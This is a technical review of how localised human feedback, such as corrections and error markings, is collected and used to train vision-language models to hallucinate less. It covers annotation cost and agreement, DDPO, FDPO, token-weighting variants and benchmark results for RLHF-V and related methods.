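Annotators who fix only the wrong segments of a response don't correct omissions. GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response as the finished RLHF-V model. Yu and colleagues attributed this mainly to GPT-4V's higher image resolution and stronger language model, so the corrections may not have caused the gap, but they didn't train the model to close it either.

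Annotators could add the missing details, but a model may not be able to detect what a person can see. Yu and colleagues had this problem when they trained their model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects as before, and the share of its responses with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%.

Marking has the same limitation. Kreutzer's students asked for a way to mark missing words and wrong word order. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues gave annotators a tag for omissions in translations. A similar tag would be harder to use for image descriptions, because there is no source sentence to check them against and no fixed list of what they should contain.

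Poor structure is also hard to correct piece by piece. When researchers asked what time a photograph was taken, InstructBLIP answered in one sentence that it was daytime. LLaVA-RLHF took three paragraphs to reach the same conclusion, including a digression about bottles, cups and a potted plant. An annotator could correct every factual error in that answer and still leave it far too long.

Sometimes a whole response depends on one mistake. Another photograph shows a man giving a thumbs-up. LLaVA-RLHF described him as talking on his phone, then used the rest of its four-paragraph answer to discuss what the call might be about and how common phones are in public places. Once an annotator corrects the first sentence, most of the rest no longer makes sense. Rewriting it all would make the new response differ from the original almost everywhere, which would lose the main advantage of a small edit.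 In a comparison, the annotator only has to choose the better answer.

### How well do annotators agree?

To measure agreement on M-HalDetect, two of the researchers labelled the same four descriptions for each of ten images. They gave the same label to 83.0% of the words, and agreement between the researchers and the regular annotators was 81.1%. Some disagreements were about where description ends and analysis begins. Others were about how much to mark. For example, one person might mark a single wrong attribute and another the whole phrase.

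These percentages overstate how reliable the labels are, because most words are accurate and so people would often agree by chance. About 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated. If two people each labelled a random 30% of the words as inaccurate, they would agree on 58% of all the words, ignoring the other categories. Gunjal and colleagues expected the disagreement to limit how accurate any reward model trained on the labels could be.

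One of the larger datasets since then comes from Mickus and colleagues, who had three people mark each of 20,000 answers in four languages. The annotators, mostly university students in Europe, earned about €15 an hour and each marked about 1,250 answers over a month. They agreed most on answers that human writers had deliberately given a single type of error, and least on randomly chosen model answers, which are closer to what annotators see when they collect training data. A common disagreement between the annotators and the writers was whether an error was an invention or a wrong description of a real object.

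*OmniHallu* (2026) reports much stronger agreement for images, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 before the team filtered the data for consensus. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The benchmark splits responses into single claims, an average of 4.2 per text about an image. If the responses were split before annotation, annotators didn't have to decide where an error starts and ends, which may explain much of the difference.

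Kreutzer and colleagues compared agreement on marking and correcting using Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between students was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. When students saw a sentence again later, their agreement with their own earlier work was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for markings. Perhaps people judge more consistently when they have to decide what the sentence should say. The comparison used only the share of words each student changed or marked in a sentence, so it measures agreement on the amount of error, not on its location.

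People can also notice that a text is bad without marking what is wrong with it. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators mark errors in translations and then give each translation an overall score. To test their attention, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, such as "squirrels tense". The annotators marked the nonsense in only 56% of cases, but scored the intact version higher in 86%. This suggests that whole-response judgements can contain information that localised feedback lacks, though the result may not carry over fully to hallucinations in fluent text, which are harder to notice than random words.

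### How long does each kind of feedback take?

The RLHF-V paper and its appendix don't report how long annotators took or what they earned. The closest measurements come from work on translation and on AI-generated images.

In the translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, a difference of about 42 seconds, which implies roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting. The paper's conclusion that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort is therefore an exaggeration. Given the choice, the students marked 62% of the sentences and corrected the rest. But six of the ten students said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though it was slower and so paid less per hour.

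Simpler labels also save time. Annotators in the study by Kocmi and colleagues took a median of 34 seconds per paragraph to mark errors as minor or major and give an overall score. A more detailed system, which also requires the type of each error, took 49 seconds. The team had no timings for overall scores alone, but estimated that the detailed system can cost up to ten times as much per item as those scores, partly because trained experts charge about twice as much.

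Having a machine mark the errors first seems to save only a little time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), experts reviewing automatic markings took 12% less time than for a first annotation of Chinese-to-English translations, and 2% less for English-to-German ones. One likely reason is that the experts still had to read and check the text, which is most of the work.

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, timed comparisons between AI-generated images. People took 52.7 seconds on average to say which of two images they preferred overall. Judging a pair on one specific quality took between 12.8 seconds (how funny the images were) and 56.1 seconds (how distorted they were). Judging all eight qualities would take about 186 seconds, or three and a half times as long as the overall judgement.

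| Task | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Mark errors in a translated sentence (Kreutzer and colleagues) | 10 seconds |
| Correct a translated sentence (Kreutzer and colleagues) | 50 seconds |
| Mark errors in a translated paragraph and score it (Kocmi and colleagues) | 34 seconds |
| Compare two images overall (Collins and colleagues) | 53 seconds |
| Compare two images on eight qualities (Collins and colleagues) | 186 seconds |

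None of these tasks is the same as checking a description against a photograph, so the times are only a rough guide. They suggest that marking can be quick, while rewriting may take several times as long.

### How much does a model learn for the money?

The quickest annotations to collect are not necessarily the most efficient, because a model may learn more from ones that take longer. Kreutzer and colleagues tested this by training a translation system on about 1,000 sentences with either corrections or markings. They scored it with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 23.9 to 24.6 with either kind. With a fifth of the corrections, which took about as long to collect as all the markings, it reached 24.1. They also measured how much editing a translation needs to match the human one. By that measure, markings gave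 more improvement for the same annotation time once the total passed about five and a half hours.

Human judges slightly favoured the corrections, preferring the new translation to the original in 49% of cases after training on corrections and 43% after training on markings. The sample was small, with 120 translations for each. BLEU scores may also have understated the benefit of the corrections, because students' stylistic changes could move the system's wording away from the reference translations.

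In the same study, the researchers replaced the markings in each sentence with a single number based on the share of words marked. The BLEU score was still 24.5. The exact locations of the errors added very little in this case, although people had to mark the errors to produce the number.

For vision-language models, nobody has published a comparison of learning per hour of annotation. But two reported figures allow a rough calculation. Sun and colleagues paid about $0.30 for each comparison in LLaVA-RLHF. When Yu and colleagues trained their model on 200 corrections, its hallucination rate was about the same as after training on 2,200 of those comparisons. If one correction does the work of 11 comparisons, it breaks even at

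$$11\times \$0.30=\$3.30.$$

This price is a calculation rather than a reported cost. In general, a correction that replaces $k$ comparisons costing $c$ each saves money if it costs less than $kc$.

At a wage of $15 an hour, $3.30 pays for about 13 minutes of work. A response in RLHF-V has about 64 words, or perhaps four sentences. If correcting each sentence takes 50 seconds, as in the translation study, the whole response takes about three and a half minutes and costs just under $0.90. At that price, a correction would be worthwhile if it replaced at least three comparisons, or six if checking the image doubled the time. RLHF-V's corrections were therefore probably cheaper than comparisons for reducing hallucinations, provided the estimate that each correction replaces 11 comparisons is roughly right.

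That figure is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from one experiment on a benchmark with 146 samples, and the comparisons came from a different project. It also covers only hallucination, while people who compare whole responses can express other preferences too.

The price of a comparison is also uncertain. The $0.30 figure is for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and more careful comparisons cost more. In MM-RLHF, annotators spent more than eight minutes on each question with long answers. The project produced about four pairs per question, so a pair took roughly two minutes, or $0.50 at the same wage. At that price, the break-even point for corrections would rise to $5.50, if one correction still replaced 11 comparisons. But better comparisons might also teach the model more, in which case a correction would replace fewer of them and the break-even point would be lower.

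The calculation leaves out another possible advantage of comparisons. A reward model trained on them, as in LLaVA-RLHF, can score far more responses than people compared. Yu and colleagues trained their model directly on the comparisons, so their experiment didn't test whether using a reward model would make up for the difference.

### When detailed feedback is a waste of money

Collins and colleagues studied this question in text-to-image models. They used about 5,000 images that people had rated by how satisfied they were with each one. One reward model learned to predict these ratings directly. Others first predicted scores for up to 12 specific qualities, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the actions in the prompt, and combined them into an overall rating. An AI system supplied the scores for the specific qualities.

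The simple reward model predicted people's ratings better, even when all the models learned from the same number of images. Its advantage was greater on a fixed budget, because the study assumed that each additional score would cost as much as an overall rating. However, when people compared images chosen by the simple model with images chosen by a detailed one, they preferred each about a quarter of the time and were unsure in the other half.

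The researchers then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that depended on only three qualities: whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on scores for these three qualities did better than one trained only on the overall verdict. Adding scores for other qualities helped little, and training only on those other scores made the results much worse.

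The feedback in these experiments consisted of scores for whole images and did not mark the parts that were wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about localised corrections. But both kinds of detailed feedback are probably worthwhile when they cover what people care about. A team that wants fewer false statements knows what its annotators should look for. If it also wants complete, well-organised and useful answers, paying people only to correct false statements could leave much of what matters out of the training data.

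## How does a model learn from a correction to part of a response?

The original response and its corrected version make a preference pair, so researchers can train on them with ordinary DPO. This method doesn't mark which words the annotator changed, but it still localises the feedback to some extent because the two versions share most of their words.

### What ordinary DPO learns from a small edit

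The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum. For each token, let

$$\ell_i(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

be its log-ratio. This is positive if training has made the token likelier in that context and negative if training has made it less likely. The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(M)$, where the margin $M$ is

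$$M=\beta\Big[\sum_i\ell_i(y_w)-\sum_i\ell_i(y_l)\Big].$$

Training increases the margin, and every token has the same weight in it.

Suppose an annotator changes "There is a clock mounted on the wall above the sofa" to "There is a framed picture mounted on the wall above the sofa", and that each word is one token. The opening words "There is a" have the same context in both versions, so their log-ratios are identical and cancel, and training neither rewards nor penalises them. At the next position the context is still the same, and training makes "framed" more likely and "clock" less likely after "There is a", as the annotator intended.

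The words "mounted on the wall above the sofa" also appear in both versions, but they follow different words, so their log-ratios differ and don't cancel. DPO makes the phrase more likely after "a framed picture" and less likely after "a clock", although the annotator had no objection to it. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem for text models, which is that terms that depend only on the preceding text cancel when two tokens follow the same text, but not otherwise. The two effects on the phrase probably largely offset each other, because they change the same parameters in similar contexts. But a long response has many such words, and the remaining effects add noise.

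In RLHF-V, the average response has 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. If the errors are spread evenly, the first comes about 27% of the way through. The terms for the roughly 18 words before it cancel exactly when the loss compares the original and corrected responses, while those for the other 46 do not. Two independently written descriptions usually diverge within the first few words, so almost nothing cancels, and any lesson about a particular error is mixed with every other difference in wording. Some of the benefit of localised corrections therefore comes from the data alone, without any change to the loss.

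### How DDPO gives the corrected words more weight

Yu and colleagues argued that the changed words reveal more about the annotator's judgement than the unchanged ones, and should count for more. Their method, dense direct preference optimisation (DDPO), divides each response into unchanged tokens $y_u$ and corrected tokens $y_c$. In the original response, $y_c$ is the wrong text that the annotator replaced. DDPO then substitutes a weighted average for the log-probability in the DPO loss:

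$$\log\pi(y\mid x)\;\rightarrow\;\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much more a corrected token counts than an unchanged one. The normaliser $N$ is the total weight, and its purpose is to stop longer responses from getting higher scores. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 0.5. Applying the same average to the reference model gives the margin

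$$M_{\mathrm{DDPO}}=\beta\,[S(y_w)-S(y_l)],\qquad S(y)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\ell_i+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\ell_i\Big].$$

Suppose both versions of a response have 20 tokens and the annotator changed two of them. Then $N=18+5\times2=28$, and the corrected tokens carry $10/28$, or 36%, of the weight instead of 10%. Now suppose that training has raised the log-ratio of each new token to 0.4, lowered that of each wrong token to −0.6 and left everything else unchanged. With $\beta=0.5$, the two margins are

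$$M_{\mathrm{DPO}}=0.5\,(0.8+1.2)=1.0,\qquad M_{\mathrm{DDPO}}=0.5\times\frac{5\,(0.8+1.2)}{28}\approx0.18.$$

The table compares the two losses at this point. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with one token's log-ratio, so it measures how strongly training acts on that token.

| | Plain DPO | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight on the two corrected tokens | 10% | 36% |
| Margin | 1.0 | 0.18 |
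| Loss | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Gradient for each corrected token | 0.13 | 0.041 |
| Gradient for each unchanged token in one version | 0.13 | 0.008 |

DDPO gives a corrected token five times the weight of an unchanged one. It does this by weakening the signal for both, but much more for the unchanged token. The smaller gradients may not matter much, because common optimisers such as Adam largely compensate for their overall size.

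DDPO's smaller margin matters more, because the loss keeps rewarding further change until the margin is large. To reach a margin of 1.0, DDPO would need log-ratios 5.6 times as large as plain DPO's. Each new token would have to become about nine times as likely as under the reference model, compared with one and a half times under plain DPO. With the same $\beta$, DDPO therefore lets the model drift further from the reference model. Comparing the two methods at the same $\beta$ changes both the emphasis on corrected words and the strength of the constraint on drift, which makes RLHF-V's ablations harder to interpret.

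The model also learns less per update from a correction in a long response than from the same correction in a short one. If the same two-token correction occurs in a response of 100 tokens, $N$ is 108, the corrected tokens carry 9% of the weight, and the margin falls to 0.05. Under plain DPO, the margin would still be 1.0.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, tested this kind of normalisation on a text-only model. Their own loss also weights tokens, but scales the weights so that they add up to the length of the response, as in plain DPO. When they removed that scaling, they raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.19 to 6.79 out of 10, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. Its length-adjusted win rate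 on a third test, AlpacaEval, rose from 60.8% to 62.0%. Normalising by length can therefore affect a model's performance, though these tests don't measure hallucination.

The normaliser also disrupts the cancellation that leaves shared opening words unaffected in plain DPO. In the clock example, the original sentence has ten unchanged words and one wrong one, so $N=15$. The corrected sentence has ten unchanged words and two new ones, so $N=20$. The opening words "There is a" have a weight of $1/20$ in the preferred version and $1/15$ in the rejected one, so DDPO makes them slightly less likely. The effect on each opening word is a twentieth of the effect on "clock".

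If the annotator deletes a hallucination without replacing it, the extra weight applies only to the deleted text. DDPO also gives all corrected tokens the same weight, whether the error was an invented person or a slightly wrong position. Some later methods have AI judges set the weights by the severity of the error.

In practice, DDPO is a small change to DPO and needs no additional models. Yu and colleagues trained for seven passes over their 1,400 pairs, or about 300 updates, in under an hour on eight A100 GPUs.

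### Learning from marked errors without a rewrite

The M-HalDetect dataset has labels for accurate and inaccurate text but no corrected versions, so there are no pairs to compare. For this dataset, Gunjal and colleagues developed fine-grained direct preference optimisation (FDPO), which applies a DPO-style loss to each labelled segment separately. If $s$ is a segment and $h$ is everything before it, including the image and the question, the loss is

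$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(c\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid h)}\Big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a segment the model should write more often and −1 for one it should write less often. The loss skips neutral segments. A single pass through the response is enough to compute the loss for all its segments.

DPO compares a response with a rival response, whereas FDPO compares how likely the model is to write each segment with how likely the reference model was to write it. The loss for the inaccurate segment containing "a clock" falls as that segment becomes less likely than it was at the start, regardless of how likely the rest of the description is. FDPO also makes segments labelled accurate more likely, so it teaches the model to repeat any hallucinations the annotators missed.

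FDPO also doesn't specify what should replace the wrong words. Suppose that after "There is a" the model gives "clock" a probability of 50%, "mirror" 30% and "picture" 10%, with 10% for everything else. If training halves the probability of "clock" and the other words share the freed 25 points in proportion to their current probabilities, "mirror" rises to 45% and "picture" only to 15%. If the object in the image is a picture, most of the freed probability has gone to another hallucination. Training on a corrected pair avoids this by directly raising the probability of "picture".

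Despite these weaknesses, FDPO reduced hallucination in InstructBLIP, the model that wrote the descriptions in M-HalDetect. Gunjal and colleagues trained only InstructBLIP's output layer and the module that selects image features relevant to the question. People then labelled its descriptions of 50 new images in the same way as the training data. The team compared FDPO with rejection sampling, in which the original model writes many descriptions and a reward model trained on the same labels picks one. The results show the percentage of words that were accurate, excluding analysis. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, and at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to its probabilities.

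| InstructBLIP version | Accurate share of words |
|---|---|
| Original model, temperature 0 | 0.71 |
| FDPO ignoring analysis, temperature 0 | 0.83 |
| FDPO ignoring analysis, temperature 1 | 0.75 |
| FDPO penalising analysis, temperature 0 | 0.70 |
| FDPO penalising analysis, temperature 1 | 0.58 |
| Best of 16 samples | 0.82 |
| Best of 64 samples | 0.87 |
| Worst of 64 samples | 0.53 |

FDPO lowered the inaccurate share of words from 29% to 17%, a relative reduction of 41%. It did about as well as generating 16 descriptions and picking the best, but it only has to generate one. With only 50 images, the small differences in the table mean little.

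FDPO learns only from the labelled descriptions, but rejection sampling has the advantage that its reward model can also score text no annotator saw. Using the same reward model to choose from 16 descriptions by other models raised the accurate share from 0.81 to 0.83 for LLaVA and from 0.48 to 0.71 for mPLUG-OWL.

Gunjal and colleagues also noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic after FDPO, and perhaps less precise. The share of words that are accurate doesn't penalise this, since "a piece of furniture" is as accurate as "a green velvet armchair". The loss doesn't penalise it either, because it makes accurate segments more likely regardless of how much they convey.

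### Why penalising harmless sentences caused more hallucinations

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of handling segments labelled as analysis, such as a remark that a street scene captures the vibrancy of urban life. They either treated these segments as neutral or penalised them along with the inaccurate ones. Penalising them removed the benefit of FDPO, and at temperature 1 the share of words that were accurate fell to 0.58.

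They suspect that the position of these sentences was the cause. InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis, followed by the token that ends the response. When training makes that closing sentence less likely, the model reaches its usual stopping point less often, so it keeps describing the image after it has run out of accurate details and begins to invent them. The team didn't compare response lengths or otherwise test this explanation.

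If the explanation is right, localised training carries a general risk. The few words that a loss targets are also context for everything that follows, so removing them can lead the model to generate text that no annotator has labelled. Corrected pairs reduce this risk because the preferred version shows how the response should continue after the edit, including where it should end.

### Where else can token weights come from?

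DDPO relies on people to show which words matter. Later methods look for that information in automatically edited data or in the model itself.

#### Marked entities

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to find the objects named in each question and answer. An image generator then removed or replaced 30% of those objects in the picture, and GPT-4o-mini changed them in the question. Their method, EMPO, adds up three DPO losses. One compares the same answer with the original and the altered image, another compares it with the original and the altered question, and the third compares two answers, as in standard DPO. Tokens that name the selected objects have a weight of 0.7, and all others have a weight of 0.3. Marking these tokens required no extra work because the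 team already had to locate the objects to make the edits.

EMPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 7.2%, compared with 19.1% for plain DPO. The token weights contributed little to this, and much less than either the image comparisons or the response comparisons. Removing the weights raised the rate to 7.5%, and raised the rate on MMHal-Bench from 25.6% to 28.1%, a difference of two or three questions. Removing the image comparisons raised the two rates to 10.8% and 34.4%, and removing the response comparisons raised them to 11.2% and 32.1%. The experiment used whole responses ranked by another model, so it doesn't show how much the weights would help with minimal edits.

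*Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) also starts from automatic edits, which change selected phrases in correct answers. It uses information about the objects involved to focus training on them.

#### Model uncertainty

Some methods give more weight to tokens whose probability depends strongly on the image. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* that this emphasises what the model already recognises well. If the model recognises the men in a picture but misses the ships behind them, the probability of the word "ships" will hardly depend on the image, so the word will get little weight even though the model most needs to learn it.

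The UE-DPO method blurs the image and checks which token the model would predict. If the model still favours that token over the one in the training response when given the clear image, the method treats the training token as uncertain. In preferred responses, uncertain tokens that depend little on the image get up to 30% more weight. In rejected responses, uncertain tokens that depend strongly on the image get up to 30% less weight, so that training doesn't suppress what the model has correctly recognised. The method adjusts only about 40% of the tokens in each response.

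These modest weights made a considerable difference on the RLHF-V dataset, which had by then grown to 5,700 pairs. Compared with plain DPO, UE-DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 60% to 48% on MMHal-Bench and from 22.9% to 17.4% on AMBER's descriptions. Nearly all of the improvement came from the preferred responses. With a larger dataset of AI preferences, the rates fell only from 38% to 37% and from 13.4% to 12.5%.

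Giving extra weight to details the model can't detect risks making it hallucinate more. In one of the paper's examples, UE-DPO gives extra weight to a mention of "other people", who are actually in the image but tiny and far in the distance. Zhang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model's visual perception may limit what it can learn from such a case. When Yu and colleagues trained their model on GPT-4V's more detailed descriptions, it hallucinated more, probably because it learned to mention details it couldn't detect. UE-DPO's overall results suggest that this effect didn't dominate, but uncertainty alone can't show whether the model neglected a detail or was unable to detect it.

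#### Attention

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Huang and colleagues asked a text-only model which of two responses was better, and measured how much attention it gave to each token in the responses when producing its one-token answer. They repeated this with the responses in reverse order, averaged the results and used the averages as weights. This takes only two extra passes through the model for each pair of responses.

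On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 49.0% with plain DPO to 60.8%, but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 54.0% to 52.1%. The tokens with the highest weights included "Yes", "False" and the beginning of "doesn't". Such words often determine whether a text answer is right, but when an image description mentions a clock that isn't there, no comparable word signals the error. A vision-language model that mistakenly detects the clock may also give it no extra weight when evaluating the description.

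Their mathematics implies that in DDPO, too, a high weight doesn't simply allow a token to change more. They put the token weights into the KL penalty of the RLHF objective and followed the same steps that lead to DPO. The weighted scores no longer correspond to a proper probability distribution, so the solution is only approximately optimal. In the resulting objective, a heavily weighted token counts more towards the reward, but moving it away from the reference model is also penalised more.

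#### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

*TARS* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) weights all response tokens equally. It masks or replaces the prompt words least related to the image, as measured by CLIP, so that the model can't rely on accidental patterns in the wording. The paper describes this as adversarial training, which alternates between finding the most harmful change to the input and training the model to withstand it, but in practice a fixed rule chooses the words, without a search for the worst case. A second loss keeps the model's internal representations similar before and after the change.

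With 4,800 pairs from the RLHF-V dataset, TARS lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER from 35.4% to 13.2%, compared with 26.4% for plain DPO. Coverage also rose, from 51.7% before training to 56.6% with DPO and 59.6% with TARS, so the model didn't hallucinate less just by saying less. Changing words in the prompts without regard to the image, and without the second loss, lowered the hallucination rate to 18.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from varying the prompts at all, and less from choosing the right words to change. On Object HalBench, TARS was only slightly better than DPO, with a response-level hallucination rate of 12.0% versus 14.0%.

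#### Comparing phrases

Phrase-level alignment, which Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2025 as HALVA, avoids the need to choose weights. An AI model replaces phrases in a correct description with plausible but wrong ones, and training raises the probability of each correct phrase relative to its altered version. The rest of the description provides context but isn't part of the comparison.

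Other teams measured moderate gains from HALVA. Zhang, Mao and colleagues report that it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 55.7% to 41.4%, and Zhang, Tao and colleagues report a drop from 54.0% to 47.3%. In the second evaluation, coverage on AMBER rose by about one point, so HALVA didn't reduce hallucinations by limiting descriptions to the safest few objects.

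HALVA's wrong phrases may be a weak point because they come from another model and may not be mistakes that the trained model would make. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) found that, for video descriptions, training with wrong phrases the model itself was prone to produce reduced hallucination more than training with phrases GPT-4o wrote using HALVA's strategy. RLHF-V's corrections already concern the trained model's own mistakes.

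### Does DPO find the important words by itself?

All these methods assume that plain DPO is bad at working out which tokens deserve credit, but there is a theoretical argument that it can do so without help. DPO's original derivation treats a whole response as a single choice. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that this leaves the credit for each token implicit. In *From $r$ to $Q^*$*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) instead treated each token as a separate choice.

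Let $V^*(x,y_{<i})$ be the best expected reward from a given point in the response onwards, after subtracting the KL penalty. For a finished response it equals the reward $r(x,y)$. The exact solution to the penalised objective, which DPO uses for whole responses, also applies to the choice of a single token:

$$\pi^*(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,\frac{e^{V^*(x,\,y_{\le i})/\beta}}{e^{V^*(x,\,y_{<i})/\beta}}.$$

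Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}=V^*(x,y_{\le i})-V^*(x,y_{<i}).$$

The log-ratio of each token, multiplied by $\beta$, is the change in expected reward that the token causes. Over the whole response, these changes sum to $r(x,y)-V^*(x)$, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. $V^*(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the DPO loss.

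Suppose a description has an expected reward of 1.0 until the model mentions a nonexistent clock, and 0.4 afterwards. In the ideal DPO model, "clock" gets a score of −0.6 and the accurate words around it get zero. PPO needs a separate value model to find this drop, but in DPO the trained model's probabilities encode it implicitly.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also looked for this effect in Pythia 2.8B, a small text-only model trained with DPO. They edited a summary to give a person a more senior job and a higher salary. When they coloured each token by its implicit value, the false statements stood out, while the values of the other words stayed about the same. The model had learned to locate errors from comparisons of whole responses. But this evidence comes from visually inspecting an example, so it doesn't show how often the model locates errors.

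The theory describes a model that has learned the preferences perfectly, but real training has a limited number of pairs. Each pair constrains only the difference between two sums. If two independent descriptions have 64 words each, the credit from one comparison must be divided among 128 words. A margin of 1.0 could come from the invented clock or from one response beginning with "The image features". Accidental differences average out over many pairs, but a stylistic habit that correlates with accuracy does not. A correction removes most of these alternatives from the start. Localised feedback is therefore still useful despite the implicit values, because it can teach the same thing from fewer examples.

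The values are also unstable during training. In a text model, *Se-DPO* (2026) found only limited overlap between the fifth of tokens with the largest implicit values early in training and the fifth with the largest at the end. In a separate test of explicitly learned token weights, the overlap was 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. A method that takes its weights from the model early in training may therefore emphasise the wrong words.

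Nguyen and colleagues argue that even DPO variants with token-level terms still model preferences between whole responses and only distribute the result over the tokens. Nothing in the loss requires the model to make the best choice at each step. Their alternative, TBPO, assumes that at every position the next token of the preferred response is better than the next token of the rejected one, after adjusting for the different text before each. It improved results on several text tasks, but the assumption fits minimal edits poorly. If a correction adds a word, everything after it shifts, and the loss compares unrelated words.

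An implicit value also doesn't prove that a token made the response better or worse. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment in language models, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, classes probability ratios as proxies unless researchers have checked them by experiment. To check the clock example, researchers could stop the response after "There is a", continue it many times with "clock" and many times with "framed picture", and compare the average rewards. A human correction is close to one run of this experiment, because both versions share the same text up to the edit. But the annotator keeps the rest of the response fixed, so the pair doesn't show what the model would have written next, such as another sentence about the time on the clock.

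## Does the gain come from localising the feedback?

Yu and colleagues report that 1,400 corrections reduced Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%, and that the resulting model, RLHF-V, outperformed LLaVA-RLHF, which had learned from 10,000 comparisons. Localised feedback is one possible reason, but RLHF-V also learned from other data, and the two projects differed in many ways besides the kind of feedback.

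### What the 34.8% reduction measures

The figure covers only errors about objects on MHumanEval, a human-graded benchmark with 146 samples. The share of responses with such an error fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share with any error fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%.

Some of this improvement came before the model learned from the corrections. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned Muffin on VQAv2, a large collection of short questions about photographs, with answers written by people. They tested a model that had only this first stage, and one that learned from the corrections with plain DPO instead of DDPO. The table shows the percentage of responses with each type of error.

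| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, no further training | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
| VQAv2 only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with DDPO (RLHF-V) | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

VQAv2 alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, accounting for half of the total fall. It mainly reduced errors about numbers, perhaps because many of its questions involve counting. It didn't reduce errors about objects or positions, so the headline figure is due to the corrections. Adding them reduced the number of responses with an object error by 18, which is unlikely to be chance. The number with any error fell by 14, which is less certain. Yu and colleagues didn't test the corrections without VQAv2, so we don't know whether they would have reduced errors more on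 their own.

On Object HalBench, which checks only for common objects, the response-level rate fell much further, from 50.5% to 12.2%. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 21.5% for the VQAv2-tuned version of Muffin before any training on corrections. If the two teams' measurements are comparable, tuning on VQAv2 accounts for about three-quarters of the fall. VQAv2's answers are very short, and tuning on them might make a model describe less, which would lower the rate without improving how well the model interprets images. On MHumanEval, however, the same tuning left object errors unchanged, so its contribution seems to depend heavily on the benchmark.

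### Does extra weight on the corrected words help?

Both models learned from the same corrections, so comparing DDPO with plain DPO tests only the extra weight. DDPO's overall rate was two percentage points lower, a difference of three responses. Even if the models differed on only three prompts and DDPO did better on all of them, three tosses of a fair coin would all land the same way a quarter of the time. DDPO had six fewer responses with position errors but four more with number errors. On MMHal-Bench, its advantage was two responses out of 96. Yu and colleagues conclude that DDPO makes better use of the corrections, but these differences are too small to show that. If $\beta$ was the same for both, DDPO also had a looser constraint on drift, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

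Fu and colleagues ran a more informative test, training LLaVA-1.6-7B on about 5,000 pairs from the expanded RLHF-V dataset and varying only the loss. They added up to three terms to plain DPO. The segment term gives more weight to the words that changed, much like DDPO. The token term controls how far the model drifts from the reference model at each token. The image term trains the model to give the preferred response a higher probability with the original image than with a noisy copy. The table shows response-level hallucination rates in percent.

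| Loss | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 11.0 | 43.8 |
| DPO + segment + token | 9.2 | 42.4 |
| DPO + image | 9.8 | 41.7 |
| DPO + image + token | 8.6 | 40.6 |
| DPO + image + segment | 6.1 | 40.8 |
| All terms | 4.9 | 39.6 |

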